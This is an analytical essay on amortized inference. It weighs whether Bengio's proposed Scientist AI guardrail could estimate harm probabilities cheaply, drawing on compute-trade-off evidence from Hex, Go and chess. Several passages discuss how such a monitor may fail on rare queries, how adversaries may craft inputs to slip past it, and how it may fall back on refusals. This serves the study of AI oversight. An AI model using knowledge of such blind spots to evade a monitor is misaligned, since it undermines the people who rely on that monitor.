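# What trade-offs between training compute and test-time compute show about amortized inference

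## The claim that a trained network makes probabilistic questions cheap

Amortized inference is a way of answering many probabilistic questions by doing one large computation in advance. Engineers train a neural network on a family of related questions, then run it whenever one of those questions comes up instead of starting a new calculation or simulation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a machine by spreading its price over the years it is in use. Amortized inference similarly spreads training compute over many queries. Training compute is all the arithmetic done before the system goes into service, including any simulation that produces its training data. A query is a single question put to the finished network, such as how probable rain is given this morning's readings from a weather station.

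Amortized inference matters to AI safety mainly because of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio wants to build an AI system, which he calls Scientist AI, that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal, is working on it. The system could serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that each action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. It would need to estimate many such probabilities quickly, and nobody can compute them exactly. The designers hope to estimate them with amortized inference. Whether they can depends on how much of the computation needed to answer a question can be done during training and how much has to wait until the question arrives. The computation done after the question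 arrives is called test-time compute, and experiments with game-playing programs and language models have measured how far it and training compute can substitute for each other.

### Why an exact answer is expensive

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explain the difficulty with wet grass. Most people could say roughly how probable it is that the grass is wet if it has rained. How probable rain is, given that the grass is wet, is a harder question, and it is the sort that people usually care about, since it runs from the evidence back to the cause. Bayes' rule connects the two:

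P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet)

Suppose that it rains on 20 per cent of nights, that a sprinkler runs on 30 per cent of nights regardless of the weather, and that either one always wets the grass and nothing else does. The grass is then wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 per cent of mornings, and the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45 per cent. This 45 per cent is a posterior probability. The posterior is the probability distribution over hypotheses or answers given the data.

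The hard part is computing the 44 per cent, because it requires covering every way the grass could be wet or dry. Two yes-or-no causes have only four combinations, but Bengio and colleagues point out that there is also other weather to consider (snow, sleet, sun, in all their varieties and mixtures), along with everything the question leaves unstated, such as whether someone turned the sprinkler on. Thirty unstated yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations, and three hundred have about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Statisticians call summing out the unstated facts marginalization, and they call the total in the denominator the normalizing constant or partition function. Some problems have structure that allows shortcuts, but in general there are none, and exact inference is infeasible.

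Scientist AI adds a further sum on top. In the lawn example the chances of rain and sprinkler were given. A system that is supposed to learn how the world works is also unsure which theory of the world is right, and Bengio and colleagues want it to keep that uncertainty. Each theory gets a weight proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, that is, the probability of the observed data if the theory were true. The prior favours short theories: every additional bit needed to write a theory down halves it, so that ten extra bits cost a factor of 1,024. The answer to a query is then an average over theories:

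P(y | x, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(y | x, theory)

Here x is what we take as given and y is what we want to know. Averaging over theories is a precaution. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will kill someone, a system that arbitrarily chose the other would report no danger. But nobody can list all the theories, let alone work out what each implies for every question.

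### Paying for each query, or paying in advance

When a sum is infeasible to compute, the classical alternative is to sample. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the best-known family of sampling methods, starts with a guess for every unstated fact, such as that it rained and the sprinkler was off. The algorithm proposes a small random change to this state and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the new state's probability to the old one's. The normalizing constant cancels in this ratio, so there is no need to compute it. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each state in proportion to its posterior probability, so the share of steps at which "it rained" holds estimates the probability of rain.

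The chain may need to run for a very long time. Probability is often concentrated in separate regions, called modes, with very improbable states between them, and a chain that moves by small changes may take exponentially many steps to get from one mode to another. Each new query requires a new run from the start.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, observed that almost all widely used inference algorithms are "memoryless", meaning that answering the same question twice takes as much work as answering two different ones. People do not seem to reason that way. For example, someone who has once found the dalmatian in a well-known puzzle picture recognizes it instantly afterwards. To test whether people also reuse earlier work in probabilistic reasoning, Gershman and Goodman described to 146 people online a small hierarchy of military officers whom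 an enemy was trying to bribe. Each officer would defect with probability 0.7 if his or her superior defected and 0.3 if the superior stayed loyal. Participants judged a series of queries, one of which contained another as a sub-problem. When the smaller query came first, people's answers to it predicted their answers to the larger one (a correlation of 0.28). When it came afterwards, the correlation was −0.11 and not statistically significant. In a second experiment, which asked for fast yes-or-no choices, people were faster on the larger query, relative to a control query of the same structure, if they had already seen the smaller one.

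These are modest effects in a toy problem, and the mechanism behind them differs from the one Bengio proposes. Gershman and Goodman described amortization as storing past answers and recombining them. A posterior network is instead a neural network trained to output, or sample from, an approximate posterior for any query in its domain, including new ones, without storing answers. Gershman and Goodman also advised in their 2014 paper that, because memory is limited, frequent inferences should be stored ahead of rare ones. A network of limited size, trained mostly on common cases, is likely to favor frequent queries in the same way, whether or not anyone intended it.

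How can a network come to output a sum that nobody has computed? The lawn is enough to show it. Let a computer simulate a great many nights, with rain and sprinkler at their stated frequencies. For each simulated morning, give the network the state of the grass, let it output a number q for the probability of rain, and penalize it by the squared difference between q and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none). If it rained on a share p of the wet mornings, the average penalty on those mornings is

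p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and this is smallest when q equals p. Training therefore pushes the output for wet grass toward 45 per cent, although the 44 per cent in the denominator appears nowhere in the procedure. Afterwards one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, gives the answer.

Training a network on simulations is a needlessly complicated way to do the arithmetic for two causes, but it may be the only way for three hundred. With that many causes, the network sees only a tiny fraction of the possible situations in training and has to generalize to the rest by exploiting regularities. For example, if three clumps of probability lie at three corners of a grid, a fourth probably lies at the remaining corner. An MCMC chain cannot use such a pattern to locate the fourth clump. The procedure is weak on rare conditions, because a condition that holds on one simulated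 morning in a million will appear in only about ten of ten million simulations. Using one set of weights for every query also reduces accuracy, and statisticians call this loss the amortization gap.

Simulating mornings works because someone can write a program that draws them with the right frequencies, but no such program exists for the posterior over theories. One can calculate or estimate a given theory's score, which is its prior times its likelihood, but there are no correctly drawn theories to learn from. Bengio's group at the Mila institute in Montreal developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for this situation. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, such as a diagram of causes and effects built one arrow at a time. The process is like water entering at the blank diagram and dividing among the possible next steps until it reaches the finished diagrams. Training adjusts the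 divisions until the flow into every half-built diagram equals the flow out of it, and the flow into every finished diagram equals that diagram's score. If both conditions hold everywhere, the training loss is zero, and the chance of building any diagram is its score divided by the total flow. That total is the normalizing constant, which the network has learned during training. If there were only three theories, with scores of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, the network would produce them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, whereas a system trained only to maximize the score could produce the first every time.

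The guarantee holds at zero loss, which real training does not reach. Bengio and colleagues compare the learner to a blind walker trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain help, but the walker can't be sure of having found every mountain without visiting every spot. Their partial remedy is to give the system all the theories that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss those. They also note that researchers had so far applied these methods only to domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to write down.

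### What the proponents propose

In a blog post, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and his doctoral student Edward Hu wrote that amortization "trades a computationally expensive training procedure for fast inference". They compared it to the way a scientist who practises solving problems for two decades gradually becomes much faster at hard questions in her field. Doing without amortization would be like skipping school and working out every answer from scratch, which they argued "won't scale to hard problems". For this reason, they ruled out MCMC and classical search algorithms such as A* as a basis for reasoning.

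Bengio and Hu also explain why the network has to be large. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing at champion level takes a very large network. They generalize that knowledge of how the world works can be compact even though the machinery for drawing conclusions from it cannot. They therefore want to split an AI system into a world model, which holds the knowledge, and an inference machine, which answers questions. Human-written text is finite, but the world model can generate as many practice questions for the inference machine as the available computing power can process, so even a huge network would not easily overfit.

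Bengio and colleagues turned this idea into a design in 2025. The inference machine trains on synthetic data sampled from the world model, so "most computations would occur during the training process" and probabilities come quickly afterwards. They note that the inference is still only approximate, and say that the computation it needs at run time "can be much lower" than that of MCMC.

In the same passage they allow for further computation on each query, which they liken to the tree search in AlphaGo and to chain of thought. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, explored many possible continuations before each move instead of simply playing what its network suggested. Chain of thought is the practice of having a language model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Scientist AI would use the extra computation to generate explanations, because a good argument can justify more confidence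 in a statement than a first impression does. They write that a network's immediate output resembles what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is quick, intuitive, not always coherent and open to manipulation. They want to add a slower component, modeled on Kahneman's System 2, that can take a variable amount of time. This component is also meant to defend against attackers who craft inputs to slip past the guardrail. The system could generate explanations and imagined cases aimed at such an input, and revise its estimate.

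By July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues had named and defined this slower component in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper describes a system that works on statements in ordinary language, each either true or false. Before training, a preprocessing step rewrites most of the raw text as records of who said what. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes the observation that a certain source made that claim in a certain year, and whether the Earth is flat remains an open variable for the system to estimate. The system's core, the Predictor Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability of y.

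It can do this in two ways. In the "system 1" mode the network returns its estimate directly. In the "system 2" mode a second trained component, the Explainer, first proposes a small set of latent statements, meaning statements whose truth nobody has observed but which bear on the question. If y is a mathematical conjecture, they might be the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, the system samples truth values from those probabilities, and the Predictor estimates y again with the sampled values added to the context. Repeating this K times and averaging gives

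Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × [Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, z_K)]

where each z is one sampled set of truth values. This is Monte Carlo averaging, with a sampling error that shrinks as K grows. It is also no longer one forward pass. Twenty samples of five statements each would take 120 evaluations of the Predictor (five to settle the statements and one for the answer, twenty times over), besides the Explainer's work in writing the statements. That is tiny next to a sum over 2^300 combinations, and still two orders of magnitude more than the direct answer.

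Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". But unless they specify otherwise, Q(y | x) stands for the full prediction, however the system produced it. Their argument that Q is accurate therefore applies to the Predictor with whatever help it had from the Explainer, and it does not establish that the single forward pass is accurate by itself.

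### Four parts of the claim

"Queries become cheap" combines four statements that can be true or false separately: (1) a query takes about one forward pass; (2) the answer is close to the posterior; (3) it is close for all queries in the domain, including rare ones; and (4) training the network takes about as much compute as ordinary training of a large language model. Any one of these is easy to achieve by giving up another. A network that answers 50 per cent to every question takes almost no compute to train or run, but it is useless. MCMC needs no training and gets arbitrarily close to the posterior for both rare and common queries if run long enough, but running it that long is impractical.

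The weak form of the claim is that a trained network answers questions in its domain with less compute than solving each one from scratch to similar accuracy. The strong form asserts all four parts of the claim. There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, and people easily mistake it for evidence of the strong form.

Bengio and Hu promise fast inference but say nothing more about how much compute a query takes. Both Scientist AI papers treat a single pass as available but often insufficient. Even the direct mode takes a little more than one pass in practice, because the deployed system would query the same Predictor again about the harm that releasing the answer might do.

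The claim that the network gets close to the posterior is the most conditional one. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and that more computation brings the network nearer to it. But a unique optimum doesn't determine how near the network gets on a given compute budget. Their 2026 paper explicitly assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior, meaning that as training goes on, the share of queries on which the error exceeds a shrinking tolerance goes to zero. From this, Bengio and colleagues derive in a few lines that confident mistakes become rare. With their caution parameter at 0.1, for example, a confident mistake would be a stated probability of harm below 5 per cent where the posterior puts it above 10 per cent. They describe their accuracy guarantees as asymptotic and leave quantifying the error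 at a finite compute budget to future work.

Some of that error is systematic. To weigh a theory, the system needs the probability of the data under it, and at scale the inference machine itself has to estimate that probability. If a theory's consequences are hard to compute, the machine will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data and so give it too little weight. Bengio and colleagues regard this as reasonable and even useful, since it is why chemists working on large molecules use the approximations of chemistry instead of the equations of quantum physics. But it also biases a system with limited compute toward theories it can calculate with, a bias the true posterior does not have.

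The claim is weakest for rare queries, as its proponents acknowledge. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a finite network "cannot compute the most accurate answer for every possible query", which was why they added run-time computation. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues expect the error on each query to vanish in the limit of unlimited training, but they acknowledge that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may be overconfident on some uncommon queries. That would hardly matter for a weather service. It matters more for a guardrail, because the actions it exists to stop are unusual almost by definition, and an adversary will look for the inputs on which it fails. The 2026 paper puts adversarial queries outside its scope. For ordinary approximation error, it proposes applying wide safety margins and withholding a prediction when uncertainty is large. That may well be the right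 policy, but it makes up for missing accuracy by refusing requests, and how many refusals users would tolerate is an open question.

Proponents have offered the least argument for their claims about the cost of training. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said of a full system: "I don't expect the cost to be really significantly different." He reasoned that Scientist AI would use the same architectures, optimization method and raw data as current models, and would change only the objective and the presentation of the data. He accepted the interviewer's point that using it as a monitor roughly doubles the cost, because a developer then has to train two models of similar ability, though he thought that a guardrail specialized in predicting harm could cost less. The safety guarantees require training from scratch, which he estimated would cost billions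 of dollars at full scale. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper but would forfeit those guarantees. The July paper also claims that a good Predictor could in principle recover everything a standard language model predicts, with the same data and compute. Bengio and colleagues support this claim with an informal argument and state that they have not verified it empirically.

There are reasons to doubt that this training would take only as much compute as training an ordinary language model. The Explainer has to propose latent statements and the Predictor has to evaluate them, so one training record takes several evaluations where an ordinary language model would need only its usual pass. More fundamentally, the 2025 paper presents it as an advantage that only compute limits accuracy, since the synthetic data never run out and a larger network always does better. If so, more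 compute keeps bringing the network closer to the posterior, and there is no guarantee of how close an ordinary amount would bring it. Bengio and Hu said that training would take a lot of compute, and justified this by the speed of inference afterward.

None of these texts commits to the strong form. Gershman and Goodman argue for a version of the weak form, about human memory. Bengio and Hu confidently defend the weak form as a general truth about hard problems. The 2025 paper also defends it and adds a claim of convergence in the limit. The 2026 paper goes furthest, since it addresses all four parts. But it assumes closeness, limits coverage to most queries, argues for its claim about training compute without testing it, and presents the single pass as one of two modes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an earlier paper on guardrails by Bengio and co-authors, is even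 more tentative. It calls amortized inference "a plausible answer" to a tractability problem that it leaves open.

The strong form is still worth testing because the guardrail nearly requires it. A monitor that checks every action of every agent will face an enormous number of queries, so each must take little computation. The few queries that matter most will be unlike most of its training data. Companies in fierce competition, as Bengio observed in the interview, have little attention to spare for a different recipe, let alone a more expensive one. If any part of the strong form fails, the guardrail will need more computation per query, more refusals or a larger training run to compensate.

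A direct test of the claim would need a trained Predictor. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). For now, the relevant measurements come from systems built for other purposes. The cleanest come from board games such as Hex, where researchers have varied training and search independently and measured how much of one can replace a given amount of the other.

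## How training compute replaced search in the board game Hex

Hex is a two-player game on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. The players take turns placing stones, and each tries to join one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Draws are impossible. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the problem harder in small steps by changing only the board size. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and measured how much computation each level of play required, both in training and when choosing a move.

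In Hex, a query is a position and the answer is a move. The system doesn't estimate a posterior, so the experiment bears on amortized inference by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because, as with Scientist AI's Predictor, the system can answer with one forward pass of the network or run it many times on the same query and combine the results.

Jones's agents were versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learns a game by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. From the current position, it follows a promising move, adds the resulting position to the tree as a new node, and runs the network on it. It then uses the new estimate to raise or lower its ratings of the moves that led there, and starts again from the current position.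 A search with a 64-node tree usually finds a better move than the network's first output. A one-node tree contains only the current position, so the move comes straight from the network.

After each game of self-play, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that its immediate output comes closer to the move selected by search. This is a form of distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce a slower procedure's results in fewer steps. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with current tools, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was almost as if one could amortize the first 1,000 steps of search into the network.

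The training compute of such a system therefore consists largely of search. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on two other games and counted roughly 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass, the step that adjusts the network's weights. When training compute replaces search in these experiments, it is mostly because earlier searches on other positions make a later search unnecessary.

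### What Jones measured

Jones trained small networks, using a 64-node search throughout training. A network with two layers of 512 neurons and about 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board, whereas an open-source replication of AlphaZero for Go used about 20 million parameters.

To compare the agents, Jones used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If an opponent's rating is higher by d points, a player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

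1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a player 400 points behind expects to win about one game in eleven. Jones set the zero of the scale at perfect play, and checked the best agents against MoHex, an established Hex program, to make sure that they had reached it. An agent at −500 would win about 5 per cent of its games against a perfect opponent. Random play on the 9×9 board is around −2,000. A fixed top of this kind is rare in AI research, and it is what makes Hex so useful here, because one can see how far an agent has left to go as well as whether it is improving.

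With the tree held at 64 nodes, the best agents' ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until they levelled off at perfect play. The slope was the same on every board size. Doubling the training compute therefore added about 150 points, which by the formula above means winning 70 per cent of games against the less-trained agent. Jones gives this win rate as roughly two thirds.

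Jones then took trained 9×9 networks and varied only the size of the search tree at test time, from 1 node to 512. Each network's rating rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off as the tree grew. Larger trees made some agents much stronger without any change to their weights.

### The exchange rate

Since extra training and extra search both raise the rating, one can ask which combinations of the two give the same rating. For 9×9 Hex, Jones found that these combinations lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in training compute removed the need for about fifteen times as much test-time compute, "down to a floor of a single-node tree search". If T is training compute and t is test-time compute, the trade-off curve is

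t = K · T^(−1.18)

The exponent comes from the exchange rate, since 10^1.18 is about 15. K depends on the desired playing strength. In Jones's fitted equation, each additional 250 Elo points requires about ten times as much test-time compute for the same amount of training.

With the coefficients rounded as Jones printed them, the fitted equation predicts that a player rated −500 and trained with 10^15 operations needs about 10^9 operations of test-time compute, which makes K about 5 × 10^26. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refits some of Jones's data, gives about 4.1 million operations per node for a network with two layers of 128 neurons, so the player needs a tree of about 240 nodes. With ten times the training, it needs about 16 nodes, and with a hundred times, about one. More training can't reduce the search further, because a system must run at least one forward pass. It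 can still make the player stronger, but each pass through the same network takes as much compute as before.

The last step of this example lies beyond the range Jones plotted for the exchange, which runs from about 10^14 to about 10^16 operations of training compute. By the same arithmetic, players rated around −1,000 or −750 reach the floor within that range, while stronger ones still need a tree. Rounding in the coefficients could easily shift the training compute at which a player reaches the floor by a factor of ten, but the players that could do without search were still well short of perfect. The plotted curves cover ratings from −1,500 to −250, so none of them describes perfect play. If the exchange rate held up to perfect play, removing the 64-node search from a perfect player would take about 34 times as much training compute (64 raised to the power 1/1.18).

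If test-time compute stays fixed, the fitted equation gives a gain of only about 300 points for ten times the training compute, rather than 500. Most of the difference probably arises because Jones fixed the search tree at 64 nodes but let the network size vary. The best agents at higher levels of training compute tended to have larger networks, which need more computation at every node. Some of the apparent gain from training compute therefore came from extra computation per move.

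Jones had expected test-time compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute and was surprised at how readily one substituted for the other. Jones's explanation is that a search at test time has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves over the entire distribution of positions. The work done in a search is lost once the move is made, but improvements from training remain in the network. In the example, training took a million times as much computation as the 240-node search, so increasing training tenfold to reduce search fifteenfold lowers total computation only if the system answers a great many queries.

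Training also spreads its effort unevenly over that distribution. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the positions AlphaZero encounters follow Zipf's law, as words do in a text, where a few are very common and most are rare. The agents' errors fell first on the most frequent positions and later on the rarer ones, even though the frequent positions were not the simplest to model. In some games, positions from the end of the game were unusually frequent, and there larger networks sometimes played worse than smaller ones. According to the paper, the larger networks had become more accurate on late positions that mattered little and less accurate on early ones that mattered a lot. Gershman and Goodman recommended the same priority for common cases when memory is limited, but it suits a guardrail poorly because a guardrail's most important queries are rare. A search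 at test time instead devotes its nodes to whatever position has come up, however rare, although it still relies on the network's evaluation of each node.

### Complete, partial and no amortization

Suppose we plot training compute on the horizontal axis and test-time compute on the vertical axis, and draw a curve through the combinations that reach a given playing strength. If networks amortized nothing, the curve would be horizontal, because a player would need the same amount of search however long its network had trained, as with MCMC. If amortization were complete, a trained network would gain nothing from search, so a tree of 512 nodes would play no better than a tree of one. The curve would then be vertical, at the amount of training that gives that strength. If amortization is partial, the curve should slope downward, because training saves some search and search can still make up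 for missing training.

Jones's curves slope downward, which rules out both extremes for 9×9 Hex over the range of training and strength in the experiment. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim that queries come to need little computation. A better-trained network reached the same standard with less computation per query, and the saving was large and predictable.

A network that benefits from search at one level of training may not need it after more training. Suppose a partly trained network picks the right move in nine positions out of ten. Search will correct some of its errors in the remaining tenth, so its rating will rise as the search tree grows. If the network is then trained until it picks the right move every time, search will have nothing left to correct, and a larger tree will no longer raise its rating. A strong benefit from search in the partly trained network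 therefore doesn't show whether amortization will eventually be complete or will stall at some point, since in both cases the network still makes errors that search can correct.

When the curve for a given playing strength reaches one node, training has replaced all the search needed for that strength, but the network may still gain a great deal from search. A −1,000 player that answers in one forward pass would probably become considerably better with a tree of 100 nodes, which would put it on the curve for a stronger player. Whether one pass is enough therefore depends on the required accuracy, which is presumably high for a guardrail.

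The strength of one-node players as training continues would show whether training can fully replace search in Hex. If their ratings rose to zero on every board with a feasible amount of training compute, amortization would be complete for practical purposes. If their ratings levelled off below zero while tree search still improved play, some of the search could not be amortized at that network size. Small boards are a poor place to look for the second outcome. A network could more or less memorize the game on a 3×3 board, so a lack of benefit from search there would mainly reflect the board's size.

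### How far the result generalizes

I know of no direct repetition of the exchange measurement, but one would be useful. The note accompanying the code for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* reports that the tree search miscalculates a constant, a bug that "likely affects the results in the paper". The paper had left unexplained why the best setting for how much the search should rely on the network's initial move probabilities was about 1/16, when earlier work had used 2, and Jones blames the bug. Because the bug affects search itself, it could have changed how much each extra node helped, and therefore the exponent. The slope would probably still be downward after a correction, since AlphaZero-style training depends on search improving on the network, but I would not put much weight on 1.18 as opposed to, say, 0.9 or 1.5.

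Jones's other main finding, the steady return on training compute, also held in two other games, but the return was much smaller. Neumann and Gros trained agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn. They repeated every training run six times and rated more than 2,000 agents. Ratings again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute until the agents approached perfect play. Playing strength, as they define it, grew as the 0.55th power of compute in both games, while Jones's data imply a power of about 1.3. At that rate, ten times the compute adds 220 rating points instead of about 500, and an agent trained with twice its opponent's compute wins about 59 per cent of their games.

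They could not explain the difference. They suggest that it might come from the games, or from the networks, since they varied only the width of theirs while Jones varied width and depth together. Whatever the cause, the failure of the two-thirds rule in Connect Four and Pentago counts against an explanation that Jones had considered. Jones had noticed that the rule matches a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Each Hex agent might similarly have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the win going to the agent that picks the better strategy. Jones called the match serendipity on the evidence available and hoped that someone would check other games.

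The exchange rate must also depend on how efficiently the training algorithm uses its compute. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) removed search from training. Their network estimates the value of each possible move directly, whereas AlphaZero uses search. To stabilize learning, they penalize the network for changing its move probabilities too abruptly and for concentrating them too much on a single move. They trained agents on five games, including Hex on an 11×11 board, and scored them on the moves the networks chose without search. Averaged over the five games, their method took 75 million simulated moves to win half of its games against a set of reference opponents. The best search-based method, a more efficient version of AlphaZero, took 300 million.

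The advantage was greatest in games with many legal moves, such as Hex and 9×9 Go, where looking ahead takes a lot of computation. The networks also worked well with search added afterwards. After equal numbers of simulated moves in training, and with both sides using 800 rounds of search per move, the Hex agent trained without search won 98 per cent of its games against the reference opponent, compared with 47 per cent for the economical AlphaZero and 8 per cent for the original. Because the opponent searched too, these figures do not measure how much search helped each agent. They do show that a network can acquire the skill without distilling it from a search, which is encouraging for amortizing inference in domains that lack a good search procedure. Ota and colleagues caution that faster learning does not imply a higher final level, and that search-based methods may still win with thousands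 of processors. On the full 19×19 Go board, their method was only about level with AlphaZero.

### The price of a harder problem

Jones also measured how much more training compute perfect play requires as the board gets larger and the game harder. With the search tree still fixed at 64 nodes, the compute needed rose about sevenfold each time the side of the board grew by one cell. The fitted equation gives roughly 1.4 × 10^11 operations for the 3×3 board and 1.6 × 10^16 for the 9×9 board, more than a hundred-thousandfold increase.

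A sevenfold increase is small compared with the growth of the game. Each cell is empty or holds a stone of one of two colours, so going from 9×9 to 10×10 adds 19 cells and multiplies the number of conceivable arrangements by 3^19, or more than a billion (though many of them could never arise in play). A system that learned positions one by one could not keep up. The networks must have been using patterns that recur across the board and from game to game, which is what the case for amortized inference relies on.

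If training compute kept growing sevenfold with each step in board size, going from 9×9 to 19×19, the size of a full Go board, would multiply it by 7^10, or about 2.8 × 10^8. Perfect play would then require around 5 × 10^24 training operations. This extrapolates well beyond the data. Jones showed that results on the smaller boards predict those on the larger ones, with an error that shrinks quickly as more board sizes are included in the fit, but only up to 9×9. A better architecture or training method could reduce the compute needed, and a Hex program can be useful without playing perfectly.

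Still, the sevenfold rule means that computation per query can stay roughly constant as problems get harder only if training compute increases, and in Hex it grew exponentially with the length of the board's side. Bengio's estimate that a Scientist AI would cost about as much to train as an ordinary language model assumes that nothing comparable happens when the queries are about the consequences of an agent's actions. The Hex results don't show whether this assumption is right, because such queries have no obvious equivalent of board size. They do give a reason to measure how training compute grows on easy queries before budgeting for hard ones. For games too large for anyone to verify perfect play, the evidence comes from chess and Go, where researchers have compared strong networks with and without their search.

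## How much of a game search a network can absorb

In chess and Go, researchers can compare a network that plays its first choice without searching to the same network using tree search, or to a search program whose judgements it learned to copy. The difference in strength indicates how much of the search the network did not absorb in training.

### Expert iteration

Most of these networks, like Jones's Hex agents, were trained by expert iteration, in which a slow expert repeatedly teaches a fast apprentice. The apprentice is a neural network, and the expert is a tree search that uses the network. Anthony, Tian and Barber named the method and tested it on 9×9 Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). DeepMind developed it independently for Go.

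Take a single position. The network proposes moves by giving each one a probability, say 60 per cent for a capture and 10 per cent for a quiet move. The search then runs a fixed number of simulations, for example 1,600. At every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. U is a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search visits it. The bonus sends the search to the capture first. Suppose it finds that the opponent has a strong reply. The capture's Q falls, later simulations go to the quiet move, and the quiet move ends with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. Training then pushes the network's probability for the quiet move toward 75 per cent, its share of the visits. The improved network guides the next round of searches, learns from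 those, and so on.

Training the network to predict the result of a 1,600-simulation search in one forward pass amortizes that search. The next search can then use its simulations further down the tree instead of rediscovering the opponent's reply.

The first network that Anthony and colleagues trained matched the results of the tree search it learned to imitate. That search used no network and evaluated positions by playing 10,000 random games to the end before each move. After training on 400,000 of the search's decisions, the network won 87 of 162 games against it without searching at all. When they added the network to the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations, which takes about as much extra time as adding the network, won only 56 per cent of games against the original. As the cycle of training and search continued,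 later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier versions that searched.

A random-playout search is a weak teacher, though. The cycle repeatedly replaces it with a stronger search, which the network must then learn to match.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known measurement of the remaining gap. The paper introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days, starting from random play. With five seconds of search per move, it reached a rating of 5,185 Elo. The same network reached 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move without looking ahead.

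By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind wins about one game in 210,000. Nobody played that many games. The ratings come from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength, and small errors add up across the chain of comparisons, so the exact size of the gap is not very reliable. But the gap certainly exists, because after forty days of distilling searches into the network, the network alone was still far weaker than the network with search.

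The network had nevertheless absorbed a good deal of search. AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament, with search running on 176 graphics chips. The 2017 AlphaGo Zero network, using one forward pass per move and no search, was rated only 89 points lower, which corresponds to winning about 37 per cent of the points in a match between them. The gap between the network and its own search stayed large because a better network also makes the search better. Comparing a network with its own search therefore shows how much searching could still add, not how much search the network has absorbed in total.

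### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to copy a fixed teacher instead of one that keeps changing. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, evaluate each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these evaluations. The largest had 270 million parameters.

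In a tournament among programs, the largest network scored 2,299 Elo and its teacher 2,711. With that gap, the network would be expected to score about one point in twelve against its teacher. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, against 99.8 per cent for the teacher. Memorization can't explain these results, because fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. Larger networks did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo, and roughly doubling the size from there added 40. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was "still beyond reach" and that it was unclear whether more scale would achieve it.

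"Without search" needs qualification. The network scores one move at a time, so choosing a move takes a forward pass for each legal move, or about 30 in a typical position. A version that named the best move in a single pass was about 250 points weaker when trained on the same amount of data. The network also had trouble finishing won games. Once several moves all looked certain to win, it switched between plans because it chose each move with no memory of the last one. When its top five moves all had estimated winning chances above 99 per cent, the program ran Stockfish and played its choice if Stockfish's evaluation matched.

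Avoiding search did not always save much computation either. Ruoss and colleagues reported that their largest network took 57 milliseconds per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, took about twice as long (116 milliseconds with 400 simulations), but its network was designed for search and its rating of 2,858 was 559 points higher.

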